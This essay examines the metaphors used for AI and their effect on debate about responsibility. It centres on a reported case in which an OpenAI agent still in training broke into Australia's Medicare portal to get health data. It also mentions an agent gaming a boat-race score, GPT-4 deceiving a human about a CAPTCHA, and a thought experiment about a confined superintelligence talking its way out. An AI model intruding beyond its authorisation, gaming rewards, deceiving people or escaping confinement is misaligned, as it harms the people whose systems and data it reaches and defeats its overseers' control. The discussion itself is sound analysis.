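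The ocean image fairly describes how the agent moved. Like water, it pressed against one wall, found no way through, moved along to the next and came in by a crack. The image also implies that the remedy is a better wall and that the responsible party is whoever looked after the wall, in this case Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. That conclusion has some merit, since *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the breach exposed a series of gaps in the country's cyber defences. But the image hides the fact that the agent, unlike water, had an assignment. It went from one health website to another because it was looking for health data.

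In the wilderness description, the agent got out of a territory where the usual rules don't apply, and the remedy is a fence. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent was an internal-only model in training, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. In most of the wilderness stories, the fence protects one town. A fence around OpenAI's training runs would protect everyone, but a research agent is not much use without an internet connection, so people had a reason to want the border open, as with the Zone in *Roadside Picnic*.

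In the ecosystem description, this agent is one of a huge number trying things out, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If a run scores well for finding the data by any means, break-ins could become more common without anybody wanting them. The remedy is to change what scores well, and perhaps to add predators. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, wants the government to use AI to find its own weaknesses before others do. Somebody chose the conditions for this agent, as Thomas Ray did for the programs in Tierra, but that responsibility is easy to miss at first because nobody planned what the agent did.

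If the agent is described as a machine, its manufacturer is responsible for running it without safety guards, and the remedy is inspection and fines. Australia's government has mostly followed this description. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching their safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly.

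| Image | What happened | Remedy it suggests | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | Water came through a crack | Repair the portal, or keep sensitive data off the internet | Services Australia, or nobody |
| Wilderness | Something crossed the border | Fence in the training runs and watch the fence | Whoever guards the border |
| Ecosystem | One creature among billions found a way to feed | Change what training rewards, and use AI to hunt for weaknesses | Nobody at first sight, then whoever set the conditions |
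| Machine | A company ran a machine without its guards | Inspect, fine and if necessary switch off | OpenAI |

Australia can adopt all of these remedies, since repairing a portal doesn't prevent anyone from fining a company. The answers about responsibility are harder to combine, because each party would prefer the description in which someone else is responsible.

None of the four descriptions covers how OpenAI reported the break-in. OpenAI waited nearly a month after recording it before telling anybody in Australia, and then wrote to a general inbox that the agency checked once a day. The planned rule on quick reporting deals with these ordinary office failures, and people can see why it is sensible without deciding what AI resembles.

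### What the images get right

OpenAI's programmers presumably never wrote an instruction to break into a health portal. The developers of a system like this write a training program, choose the data and the tasks, and decide which results count as good. The program then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the results improve. The model's behavior when a locked website keeps it from finishing a task is a by-product of those adjustments. Nobody can look that behavior up in the code, and in this respect the model does resemble something that grew.

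The makers also understand the result only partly. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes "something fiendishly complex" inside AI systems that people can neither fully explain nor predict. An AI executive might exaggerate the mystery to make the product sound impressive. The Medicare case is better evidence because it is embarrassing to OpenAI, which learned of its own agent's actions almost two months later, when it searched through old records.

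AI developers can still study their systems far more closely than the solarists in *Solaris* could study the ocean. The solarists could never repeat an experiment, and their instruments came back altered. An AI developer can copy a model, give it the same task a thousand times and record each step. OpenAI's records showed that the agent had created a test file and read it back. The ocean image therefore describes the position of an outsider who encounters an AI, such as a clerk at Services Australia, much better than that of the company that has the records.

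The ecosystem image fits in that many AI agents now act at once and affect each other. In *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, the columnist Peggy Noonan mentions a website where AI models communicate with one another, whose founder compares them to a new species that is smarter than us. The comparison goes too far, because a species reproduces by itself, whereas companies decide which models to train, copy and retire. The models are closer to Butler's sheep than to the flies in *The Invincible*, although a large group of them can still do things that no company planned.

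### Owners, budgets and a six-week delay

The phrase "internal-only model" makes sense only if a company decides which of its models the public may use. The company also sets the budget and the release date, and it can delay the release.

Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's head. Amodei's two main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) better against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). He says that no incident prompted the delay.

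In the essay containing the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the image of building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. But the title still uses a wilderness image. "Frontier" is the industry's usual word for the most advanced models, and it makes them sound like land that was there before anyone arrived.

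One commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after a public statement. The doubt matters for judging Anthropic's sincerity, but either way people at the company chose the month, and comparing AI to a tide hides that choice.

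The delay is much weaker evidence that anyone can choose the pace of the whole industry. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so such a slowdown would probably also need an international agreement. A company can therefore slow down by weeks, and perhaps by months, before it has to worry about what everyone else is doing.

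### Who is causing the flood?

Critics say nature images hide choices like Anthropic's. In *International AI Narratives Research*, a talk given at Cambridge, Daniel Stone (2024) takes an example from the European Parliament. The passage describes AI progress as a steady stream that surges forward and erodes traditional boundaries. In this image, society must reinforce itself and "prepare for a deluge of unintended consequences", much as it prepares for natural disasters, with an emergency plan, safety inspections and, if there is time, new protective infrastructure.

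Stone, who analysed about 300,000 words of talk about AI, finds the passage unusually coherent because every phrase in it describes the same bad weather. But it doesn't answer the question "Who is causing this?" A listener might suppose that AI progress "just woke up one day and decided to flood a valley". If nobody is causing the flood, Stone argues, people can't discuss who should fix it or who gains and loses from it.

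The list of precautions supports Stone's complaint. Everything on it is work for the people downstream, who have to plan, inspect and build. Nobody asks whether someone upstream could release less water.

Noonan's column compares AI to a tsunami. People on a beach watch it come in, think "We can't stop it" and wonder which way to run. By the end, Noonan isn't sure there is any high ground. The column passes on advice from Matt Shumer, an AI executive, to learn the tools seriously and adapt. That is sensible advice for a tsunami, because adapting is all anyone can do about one.

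Yet Noonan names several of the people who make AI and asks whether they want to help humanity or are after power, money and victory. Noonan also makes a version of Stone's complaint, remarking that the heads of AI companies tend to be good at "the warning that offloads responsibility". So a writer can compare AI to a tsunami and still be suspicious of the people who make it. But the image seems to affect what Noonan thinks anybody can do about them, since the column mentions no regulators people could turn to.

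Companies can do the same thing in their own statements. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company's apology for the break-in, begins well by admitting that "our models" entered government websites without authorisation. The next paragraph describes the break-in as a new kind of incident which "represents an emerging global challenge". Both descriptions are true, but the second leaves out the company's role and could equally describe a natural event such as a drought.

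The Conversation (2026) traces the habit to a belief that the political theorist Langdon Winner named "autonomous technology" in 1977. People who hold it think of technology as an outside force that develops by itself and then changes society. It advises writers not to make AI the subject of a sentence when it is really a tool. This is useful advice, because "OpenAI trained a model without its usual safeguards and connected it to the internet" gives quite a different impression from "an AI breached Medicare". But applied too strictly, it could lead to "OpenAI hacked Medicare", which would suggest that someone at the company picked the target, and there is no sign that anyone did. The most worrying thing about the case is that the agent picked it, and that is hard to say without making the agent the subject of a sentence.

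### A stream that is hiring engineers

In the European Parliament's flood image, people can build a wall against the water, but in *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare people to the water itself. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They say humanity is more like "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", though it likes to think of itself as a ship's captain who picks the destination. In their image, banning a technology puts a barrier in the stream, which delays the water but doesn't stop it.

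Their essay gives evidence as well as an image. Inventors often arrive at the same thing independently and at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. Civilisations that had never met developed similar farming, cities and bureaucracies. Attempts to hold back very useful technologies have often failed. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and the attempt collapsed within five years.

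Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like an exception, but they argue that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage, while AI that replaces human workers would do so quickly. They conclude that such AI is inevitable, add that it is desirable, and end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

Drago criticizes the job advertisement in *Technocalvinism*, pointing out that people who truly think an outcome is inevitable don't need to recruit anybody to bring it about. He compares Mechanize to Marx, who declared revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet calling for one. But Mechanize claims in its essay only that it can hasten the outcome, and recruiting people for that is consistent with thinking the outcome inevitable.

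Drago's objections to the evidence are more serious. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts, so a society can have an idea and leave it unused. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal, which changed which energy sources were cheap later. Drago also thinks the theory can't be tested, because if people successfully hold back a technology, the theory's defenders can always reply that the technology can't have offered a decisive advantage.

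The essay's test case is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit them. But only nine countries have them now, though several others, including Japan and Germany, could probably build them. This record doesn't fit the claim that people control such technologies, or the image of a stream very well either.

Another reply, the post *water above the ocean*, keeps the water metaphor. It agrees that technology largely shapes society, but points out that a good deal of the world's water sits above the ocean, in lakes, clouds and glaciers, sometimes for a very long time. How a change happens also matters, even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was going to lose its empire sooner or later, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The post concludes that people who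 speed things up shouldn't pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that humanity is poorly coordinated now but could become better at it. Comparing humanity to a stream hides this possibility, because a stream can't deliberate about where to go.

Barnett and colleagues have good evidence that stopping one inventor seldom stops an invention. They have much less evidence that its date and form don't matter, and they concede that barriers cause delay. Most of the people who want to slow AI down want that delay so that there is more time to make AI safer. Although the essay reads as a rejection of their position, Barnett and colleagues therefore grant most of what they are asking for.

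### Who owns the pond?

"Ecosystem" sounds much friendlier than "deluge", and technology companies like to apply it to themselves. Jiang (2023), in *(AI)SLAND ECOLOGIES*, objects that the word leaves out small developers' dependence on a few large firms. The companies advertise open ecosystems in which small developers can flourish, but those developers train their systems on computers rented from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and sell the results through the same three firms.

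Jiang also traces the word "ecosystem" back to Arthur Tansley, the ecologist who helped to introduce it in the 1930s and thought that such systems tend towards a mature balance. Jiang thinks the AI business thrives on imbalance, because the firms with the most computers and data can use them to get further ahead. The word also makes AI sound weightless, although AI depends on mines, batteries and data centres, and uses up minerals that took billions of years to form.

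This criticism is most convincing against "ecosystem" as sales talk. It applies less well to science fiction, since a novel like *The Invincible* gives readers no reason to expect an ecosystem to be open, balanced or good for small businesses. Both uses leave out ownership, though. The makers of Lem's flies disappeared millions of years ago, and the frogs in the sales brochure live in a habitat that nobody owns.

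Jiang still favours ecology, but turns to Indigenous traditions from Pacific islands and elsewhere, in which people, animals and land are relatives. The article suggests many different, smaller AI systems in place of a few enormous ones. An island is a place, so this is also a landscape metaphor. It seems more suitable for people who would like to live among AI systems than for people who have to investigate one.

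### In defence of the flood

The owners of AI companies are less free than "someone chose this" implies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay published before the delay was announced, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and worsen the risks. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. Its managers might truthfully describe this pressure as a current. The treatise in *Erewhon* makes the same point about steam engines, and people who ask only which executive is to blame will miss it.

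But unlike water, the people who make up this current watch each other, and they can slow down if a rule binds them all. In the September essay, Amodei therefore asks democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace together, and asks the United States to seek an understanding with China. He runs one of the competitors, so readers may reasonably check whether the proposed rules would suit Anthropic. Even if they would, if competition prevents each company from slowing down, that is a reason to take the demand to governments.

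A flood can also be someone's fault. Stone's improved version of the European Parliament passage keeps the water and adds a dam. In this version, if governments don't shore up their existing policies, the dam wall may break and the steady stream will become a surge. When a dam breaks, the people who live below it usually know who is responsible.

*Like rocks, like water* presents water even more favorably. One passage compares AI to a river, which has no will or spite, and says people are mistaken to picture it as a tiger, an adversary that might eat them. People can drown in a river, but they can also swim in it, sail on it and dam it for electricity. Here the water image is an argument for engineering and hardly sounds resigned.

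The dam image helps with only half of the Medicare case. Stone's version would rightly send an inspector to Services Australia, which had left a hole in the wall, but not to OpenAI, because it leaves out whoever is filling the reservoir. A writer could easily add that person, but flood metaphors seldom include one, probably because real floods come from rain. Experiments would be needed to show whether any of this makes listeners more passive.

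### Machines mislead too

After an incident like the one in June, OpenAI can repair a good deal by restricting an agent's access to the internet, changing its training and watching it more closely. People who think of AI as a machine tend to imagine an engineer who knows what each part does and can find the fault, but there is no faulty line of code for OpenAI to find and delete. The agent was more or less doing its task of getting information about medical spending, but in a way that nobody wanted.

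Plain technical verbs don't solve this problem. The Conversation recommends "process", "compute", "calculate" and "predict" for what AI systems do. These verbs are accurate, but a report that the model had "calculated" its way into a government server would leave most readers less worried than they should be.

These choices of image can influence law. *AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, including an organism, an evolutionary process and a frontier, but not an ocean. According to Maas, a metaphor can affect what engineers build, which researchers study a technology's effects, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies look natural and how courts apply the law.

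Court cases are the easiest examples to follow. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described them as collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. If that is right, the companies have been copying. Others compare the software to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting but keeps no copy of it, which might be legal. Part of the disagreement is about what the software does, and evidence can settle that part. The comparison still matters because judges reason by analogy, deciding which old case the new one resembles.

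Maas doesn't recommend a single best metaphor, and says each may suit some purposes but not others. Lawmakers who treat AI as a product can use product safety law, which already exists and is familiar, but Maas warns that this law may not cover dangers that arise during development. The warning closely fits the Medicare case, because OpenAI's agent was still in training and wasn't for sale. A country that checked only the AI systems on its market could have inspected them all in June without finding it.

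Australia's government has accepted a recommendation that its agencies consider a broader "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that develops an AI model if the model does harm and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone intended the harm or wrote the code for it, so the offence could hold developers responsible even when their model's behaviour surprises them.

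Burke defended the plan to update the criminal law by saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A gun is a machine with an owner, so this comparison implies that the owner is responsible, unlike the images of the wave and the stream. But anyone can check whether a gun is loaded by opening it. OpenAI could look inside its model whenever it liked, but it would have found billions of numbers, which are much harder to interpret than a loaded chamber.

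## Did the images pass from fiction into public debate about AI?

Someone who calls AI an ocean may have read *Solaris*, or may just have been to the beach. Writers imagined thinking oceans and machine ecosystems long before most people had used an AI system, but coming first doesn't make them the source. An image that did pass from a story into public debate should have left some trace of the story in what people say. Such traces differ in strength:

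| Grade | What the speaker does | Invented example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Names the work | "AI is like the ocean in *Solaris*." | The speaker at least knows of the work |
| Marked | Uses a detail found only in the work | "The model builds mimoids of whatever we show it." | The detail came from the work, perhaps at second hand |
| Similar | Uses an image that the work also uses | "AI is an ocean." | Very little, since there are oceans outside books |

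Mentioning a work of science fiction in a debate about AI doesn't prove that the work influenced the speaker, because people often quote a book to illustrate an idea they already had. The evidence is stronger if the speaker also describes AI the way the book describes its machine. Looking for named works can also miss real influence, because people forget where they got their ideas.

### Works that people in AI name

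The oldest case is Turing's mention of *Erewhon* in 1951, which brought at least one story about evolving machines into the discussion of AI almost as soon as that discussion began. But he cited it only in passing, for its prediction that machines would take control, and left out its comparison of humans and machines to bees and clover.

The best-known recent borrowing is the title of Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which describes what AI could do for health, poverty and peace if everything goes well. The title comes from Brautigan's poem, which a footnote links to without comment. But Amodei's own summary of powerful AI is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works much faster than people. Although a country is a place, this image is mainly about the inhabitants, who behave like very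 good employees.

Amodei is wary of science fiction. He thinks talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take claims about AI less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable. Near the end of his essay, he nevertheless discusses Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, whose hero comes from a utopia called the Culture and beats the emperor of a brutal empire at the game that decides who rules there. Amodei admits in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule, and calls science fiction "one of our only sources of expansive thought experiments about the future".

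The superintelligent machines that run the Culture in Banks's novels seem relevant, but Amodei uses one of the novels to argue that fairness and cooperation tend to win. He took a title from another literary work in which machines look after people.

Vernor Vinge wrote both novels and forecasts. His own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first published piece on the singularity, the point at which machines or enhanced humans become cleverer than people and the old rules stop applying. The idea became popular through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper he gave at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

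Nine of the thirty entries in the source list of Vinge's paper are works of fiction, two of them his own. He cites Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, in which intelligent cells overrun North America, to illustrate how fast the change might come. He also mentions the law in Frank Herbert's *Dune* against machines that imitate the human mind, and argues that such laws only ensure that somebody else builds the machines first. The list doesn't include *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which Vinge had published the year before, and the paper doesn't use that novel's image of an ocean with intelligent shallows and unintelligent depths. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) uses his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* to illustrate a future in which hardware and software stop improving.

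In Vinge's account, forecasting mostly influenced fiction, rather than the reverse. He says that writers who tried to predict technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now even an empire within the solar system seemed to lie beyond the wall. Vinge used the zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep* to get round it.

Vinge's 1993 paper uses a landscape image, an avalanche. Vinge thinks competition makes the singularity inevitable if it is possible at all, but he points out that small things set off even the largest avalanche, so people can still influence how it starts, though nobody may know which nudge is the right one. The avalanche is a more useful image than most natural disasters because it gives people this influence.

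### How language models became shoggoths

The best-documented image to pass from fiction into public debate about AI is the shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931. In the story, explorers in Antarctica find the dead city of an alien species that had made shoggoths as servants. The shoggoths were shapeless masses of jelly that could grow whatever organs a job required, and they eventually destroyed their makers.

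*Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (2024), by Goujon and Ricci, is the fullest history of the comparison with AI and analyses 1,271 posts from the social network X. The comparison began in June 2015, when somebody leaked a picture made with an image technique that Google was about to publish. The picture showed a slug-like thing with many eyes, and a commenter on the forum Reddit asked whether the computer had "created Shoggoth", meaning the picture rather than the program. For the next seven years, people mostly used the word for slimy-looking computer-generated images.

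Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* dates the earliest known drawing of a language model as a shoggoth to 30 December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. Someone had written on Twitter that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and had modified it to be understandable. Another user, Tetraspace, replied with a crude drawing of two tentacled creatures, one labelled "GPT-3" and the other "GPT-3 + RLHF". The second was the same creature wearing a small smiling mask. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The joke is that this training hides something alien without changing it.

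The drawing spread quickly among people who follow AI. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed it in January 2023, and Elon Musk posted a version. In March Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used a more elaborate version to explain the stages of training, in a series of posts with nearly 700,000 views. *The New York Times* ran an article about the drawing at the end of May. Goujon and Ricci found that posts then became less frequent, but RLHF Book, an online guide to reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the meme as "in many ways" stronger than ever and shows shoggoth stickers from a party in December 2025.

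The shoggoth easily counts as marked, because its name appears only in Lovecraft and his imitators. The meme kept the name but much less of the story. According to Hedonic Escalator's *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, Tetraspace wanted a recognisable shorthand for something inhuman and incomprehensible. Goujon and Ricci traced even the creature's outline to a monster from the webcomic *Homestuck* rather than to Lovecraft.

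Most versions of the shoggoth leave out details from Lovecraft that fit a chatbot better than the tentacles do. Hedonic Escalator explains that the shoggoths took instructions in language, though it was unclear what language meant to them, and that their only voice was an imitation of their makers'. Lovecraft gives them a brain that "echoed the will of the Old Ones without always obeying it". He gives no motive for their revolt, which reads more like a malfunction than a bid for freedom. These details might help people explain the Medicare break-in more than another drawing of a shoggoth would.

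The shoggoth is a creature, not a place, so its success doesn't count as a success for the ocean and wilderness images. But it is a borderline case, because it has no face of its own and no fixed shape, and is physically closer to the ocean in *Solaris* than to HAL. In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), Farrell and Shalizi name Lovecraft's story and then take the image further from a person, arguing that markets and bureaucracies are much older cousins of language models. People live inside both, as they might in a wilderness, without being able to see the whole of either.

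### A creature from no particular book

Jack Clark names no work of fiction in his October 2025 speech, though his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" may remind readers of Lovecraft. He opens with a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, which turn out to be clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, the creatures are still there when the light goes on.

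The nearest thing to a source is Clark's remark that "like all the best fairytales, the creature is of our own creation". This is a strange description of fairy tales, since people in the stories make the gingerbread man but not most of the wolves and witches. *Frankenstein* fits better, and some listeners probably thought of it, but nothing in Clark's wording is unique to that book.

Clark does refer to novels, mentioning *The Three-Body Problem* in *Import AI 457* while describing an old computer virus that secretly corrupted scientific calculations. But Clark's comparison of AI to a force of nature came from astronomy. In a post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic co-founder warns that you should be afraid of AI*, Clark expects the world to bend around AI as things bend around a black hole.

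A resemblance between two images is weak evidence that one influenced the other. In the speech, Clark imagines a new hammer coming off a factory line and saying, "I am a hammer, how interesting!" On the planet in Schroeder's novel *Ventus*, rocks were meant to announce "I am flint". There is no sign that Clark had the novel in mind, and anyone who wants self-awareness to seem peculiar will probably pick a humble object. Since images this similar can be a coincidence, the fact that two people both mention the sea is even weaker evidence of influence.

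### Floods that needed no novel

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec described human abilities as a landscape and the performance of computers as water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lay in the lowlands, which had begun to flood half a century earlier, driving out human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, where Moravec placed chess and theorem proving. Hand-eye coordination and social interaction were among the high peaks, and he expected the water to cover those within another fifty years.

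Moravec's rising flood is one of the most influential water images in AI, and it may owe nothing to science fiction. It comes at the end of a paper about computer hardware, in which Moravec estimates how much processing power would match a human brain and predicts that home computers will have it before 2030. He probably knew Vinge's 1993 paper, since a copy, titled *Technological Singularity*, is on his website, but that paper contains no flood. Moravec's wording does recall the story of Noah, since he proposes that people build "Arks" as the water nears the peaks.

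The image's later use is easy to trace because the physicist Max Tegmark credited it to Moravec. Tegmark redrew the landscape for his book *Life 3.0* (2017), with a caption reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, a page on the site LifeArchitect. Height stands for how difficult a task is for computers, and sea level for what computers can do. Tegmark's sea is therefore a measure of ability, with no mind to contact or understand, unlike the ocean in *Solaris*.

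Noonan could have written about an AI tsunami without borrowing from fiction, because people used water as an image of trouble and change long before there were computers. Hamlet considers taking arms against "a sea of troubles", and in 1980 the futurist Alvin Toffler called his book about the coming information society *The Third Wave*.

The linguist Brigitte Nerlich has collected metaphors for AI from blogs, articles and social media. In *Hunting for AI metaphors* (2024), she groups the tsunami with the nuclear bomb as a metaphor for AI's impact. In some of her examples the tsunami crashes into the labour market, and in others people hope to ride it. She lists the shoggoth separately, among metaphors that treat AI as an agent, with the Terminator, the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice. So the images in her list that come from stories are mostly characters, and the water imagery comes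 from ordinary speech.

Nerlich's main exception is the Library of Babel, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library that holds every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish. People do compare language models to this fictional place, but it only stores text and has no mind. She also thinks such literary comparisons give neither understanding nor the illusion of it to anyone who doesn't already know them. None of the thinking oceans, guarded zones or machine swarms from the novels appears in her list. The list does include "ecosystem", but in that metaphor the ecosystem is human knowledge and AI is an oil spill in it.

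In *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), a later post on Making Science Public, Nerlich compares two lists of metaphors that she compiled with the AI model Claude. The 2024 list includes a "knowledge ocean" alongside an "Infinite Encyclopaedia", so this ocean too is a store of information. She reports that both metaphors have largely vanished from academic discussion, but this may not be a real change in how people talk, because the first list came from public talk about chatbots and the second from academic papers. Water still appeared in 2025, as the "deluge" of AI slop, meaning worthless machine-made text and pictures. Here the water stands for AI's output, which people complain about having to wade through.

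Nerlich's posts collect examples without counting them, so they can't show how often people say these things. They are still good evidence of what was in circulation, which apparently didn't include *Solaris* and similar works.

### Have technologists misread the stories?

Fiction might have shaped AI in a less visible way, through the people who build it. The historian Jill Lepore thinks it has, as she explains in *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, an August 2026 *Scientific American* interview about her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. An artificial state, in her sense, is one in which machines owned by corporations govern people who never consented to it. She says that science fiction nearly always treats this as a nightmare, and that the people now building it have read a lot of science fiction but read it badly.

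Lepore's favourite example is E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909). Forster's characters live alone in cells inside a vast Machine that supplies everything they need, until it breaks down and they die. Like the people on Ventus, they live inside a machine. Lepore, a critic of the industry, cites the story in an argument about data centres and corporate power, and uses it to ask who gave the machines so much power. By the standard used here, this is one of the clearest cases of a machine environment passing from fiction into public debate.

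Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, takes up Lepore's complaint. Finn, who directs a centre at Arizona State University that brings writers and scientists together, finds it hard to understand how anyone could treat the *Terminator* films, or even *Her* (2013), as a goal. In *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with his operating system, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, referred to the film when introducing a new version of ChatGPT. AI researchers also joke nervously about building Skynet.

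Finn's examples are weaker than they look. A researcher who laughs nervously about Skynet presumably understands that Skynet is bad, and Altman may have wanted only the film's pleasant voice, not its plot. The examples also concern machines imagined as persons, so even if Finn is right about them, they are little evidence about the influence of ocean images. He describes the industry as a whole as "the current AI tidal wave", and in the same sentence he says that its seeming inevitability results from human choices.

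Finn suggests that fiction could also influence AI directly, even if no engineer had read any. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including stories about AI, and he argues that these stories shape what the models become. He points out that models readily take on different identities when a user sets up a scene, and that Anthropic has trained some models on stories about AI assistants giving sound advice in morally unclear situations. But those stories too are about assistants, and it isn't obvious what a model would learn from a story about an ocean that never answers.

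Heffernan goes further than Lepore or Finn. She thinks literal readings have turned fiction into a myth that the industry believes, and that fear of superintelligent machines distracts from the environmental and social damage the industry does. She describes a cycle of "fiction directing science". For example, Stanley Kubrick consulted computer scientists for *2001*, and the film's picture of AI then shaped AI research.

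This example is evidence that fiction influenced researchers, but not that the idea originated in fiction. By Heffernan's own account, Kubrick got his vision of evolving, intelligent machines from scientists, and other researchers then took it from his film. Her point about distraction could be right wherever the fear came from. An executive may well prefer to talk about a future takeover rather than this year's electricity use, but that preference isn't evidence about whether a takeover could happen.

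### The arguments without the stories

The usual reply to Heffernan is that people can state and judge the case for worrying about superintelligence without any story. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of that case in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes. He argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

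Some arguments about advanced AI don't depend on images from fiction, and readers can dispute them step by step. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than people imagine, because extra intelligence can't make cells grow faster or supply missing data. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* bases its argument on estimates of the brain's processing power and of when hardware will match it. Those estimates may be wrong, but readers can check them against evidence about brains and computers.

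Some of the arguments do contain small stories. To argue that confining a superintelligence wouldn't work, Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, he says, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. This is fiction of a sort, but readers can change its assumptions and see how the outcome changes. For instance, if the masters never act on advice they don't understand, the prisoner may remain confined for a long time.

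Other evidence comes from what machines have done. Clark's speech describes a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing video game for points. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove in circles to hit a barrel worth a high score, repeatedly setting the boat on fire. Clark and Amodei published a recording, and viewers don't need to have heard of HAL to see that the boat's behavior is silly.

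Stories probably affect how people retell the arguments. Clark quotes a passage in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas describes a future where machines overtake human intelligence, "become malevolent" and eventually cause human extinction. The bank says that this is a recurring theme in science fiction but that scientists take it seriously. Films may need malevolent machines, but Good's argument doesn't depend on malevolence, and the boat example involved none.

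The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites, hired a human to solve it and claimed to have poor eyesight. One audience gasped at the story. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls Harari's version "wildly misleading" and compares it with the transcripts of the experiment, which show that the researchers gave the model more help than he mentions.

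## How many people picture AI as an ocean, a jungle or a living system?

When researchers asked Americans for a metaphor for AI in 2023 and 2024, about one in 28 gave an answer in the category that includes plants, ecosystems, oceans and jungles. Far more people named a calculator, a brain or a search engine.

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues recruited about a thousand people a month on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They collected twelve months of data, with gaps, between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked participants, who knew there were no wrong answers, to give the best metaphor for how AI works by completing a sentence that began "AI is like".

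The researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage participants from taking metaphors from ChatGPT. They also asked ChatGPT the same question 100 times and removed 276 answers that closely resembled its replies, leaving 11,790 answers.

Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar numbers, and used these to sort most of the answers into 50 groups. The researchers discussed these groups and merged them into 20. About 1,160 answers, nearly a tenth of the total, fitted none of the 20. The table gives the six largest groups, the three that involve nature, and the smallest.

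| Group | Answers | Share of all answers | Typical comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 1,233 | 10.5% | A calculator, a hammer |
| Brain | 1,187 | 10.1% | An external or electronic brain |
| Search engine | 1,029 | 8.7% | A smarter Google |
| Assistant | 941 | 8.0% | A personal assistant |
| Robot | 886 | 7.5% | The Terminator, a smart fake human |
| Computer | 858 | 7.3% | A computer that thinks |
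| Lifeform | 229 | 1.9% | A plant, a tree, an ecosystem |
| Animal | 210 | 1.8% | A dog, a parrot, a tame wolf |
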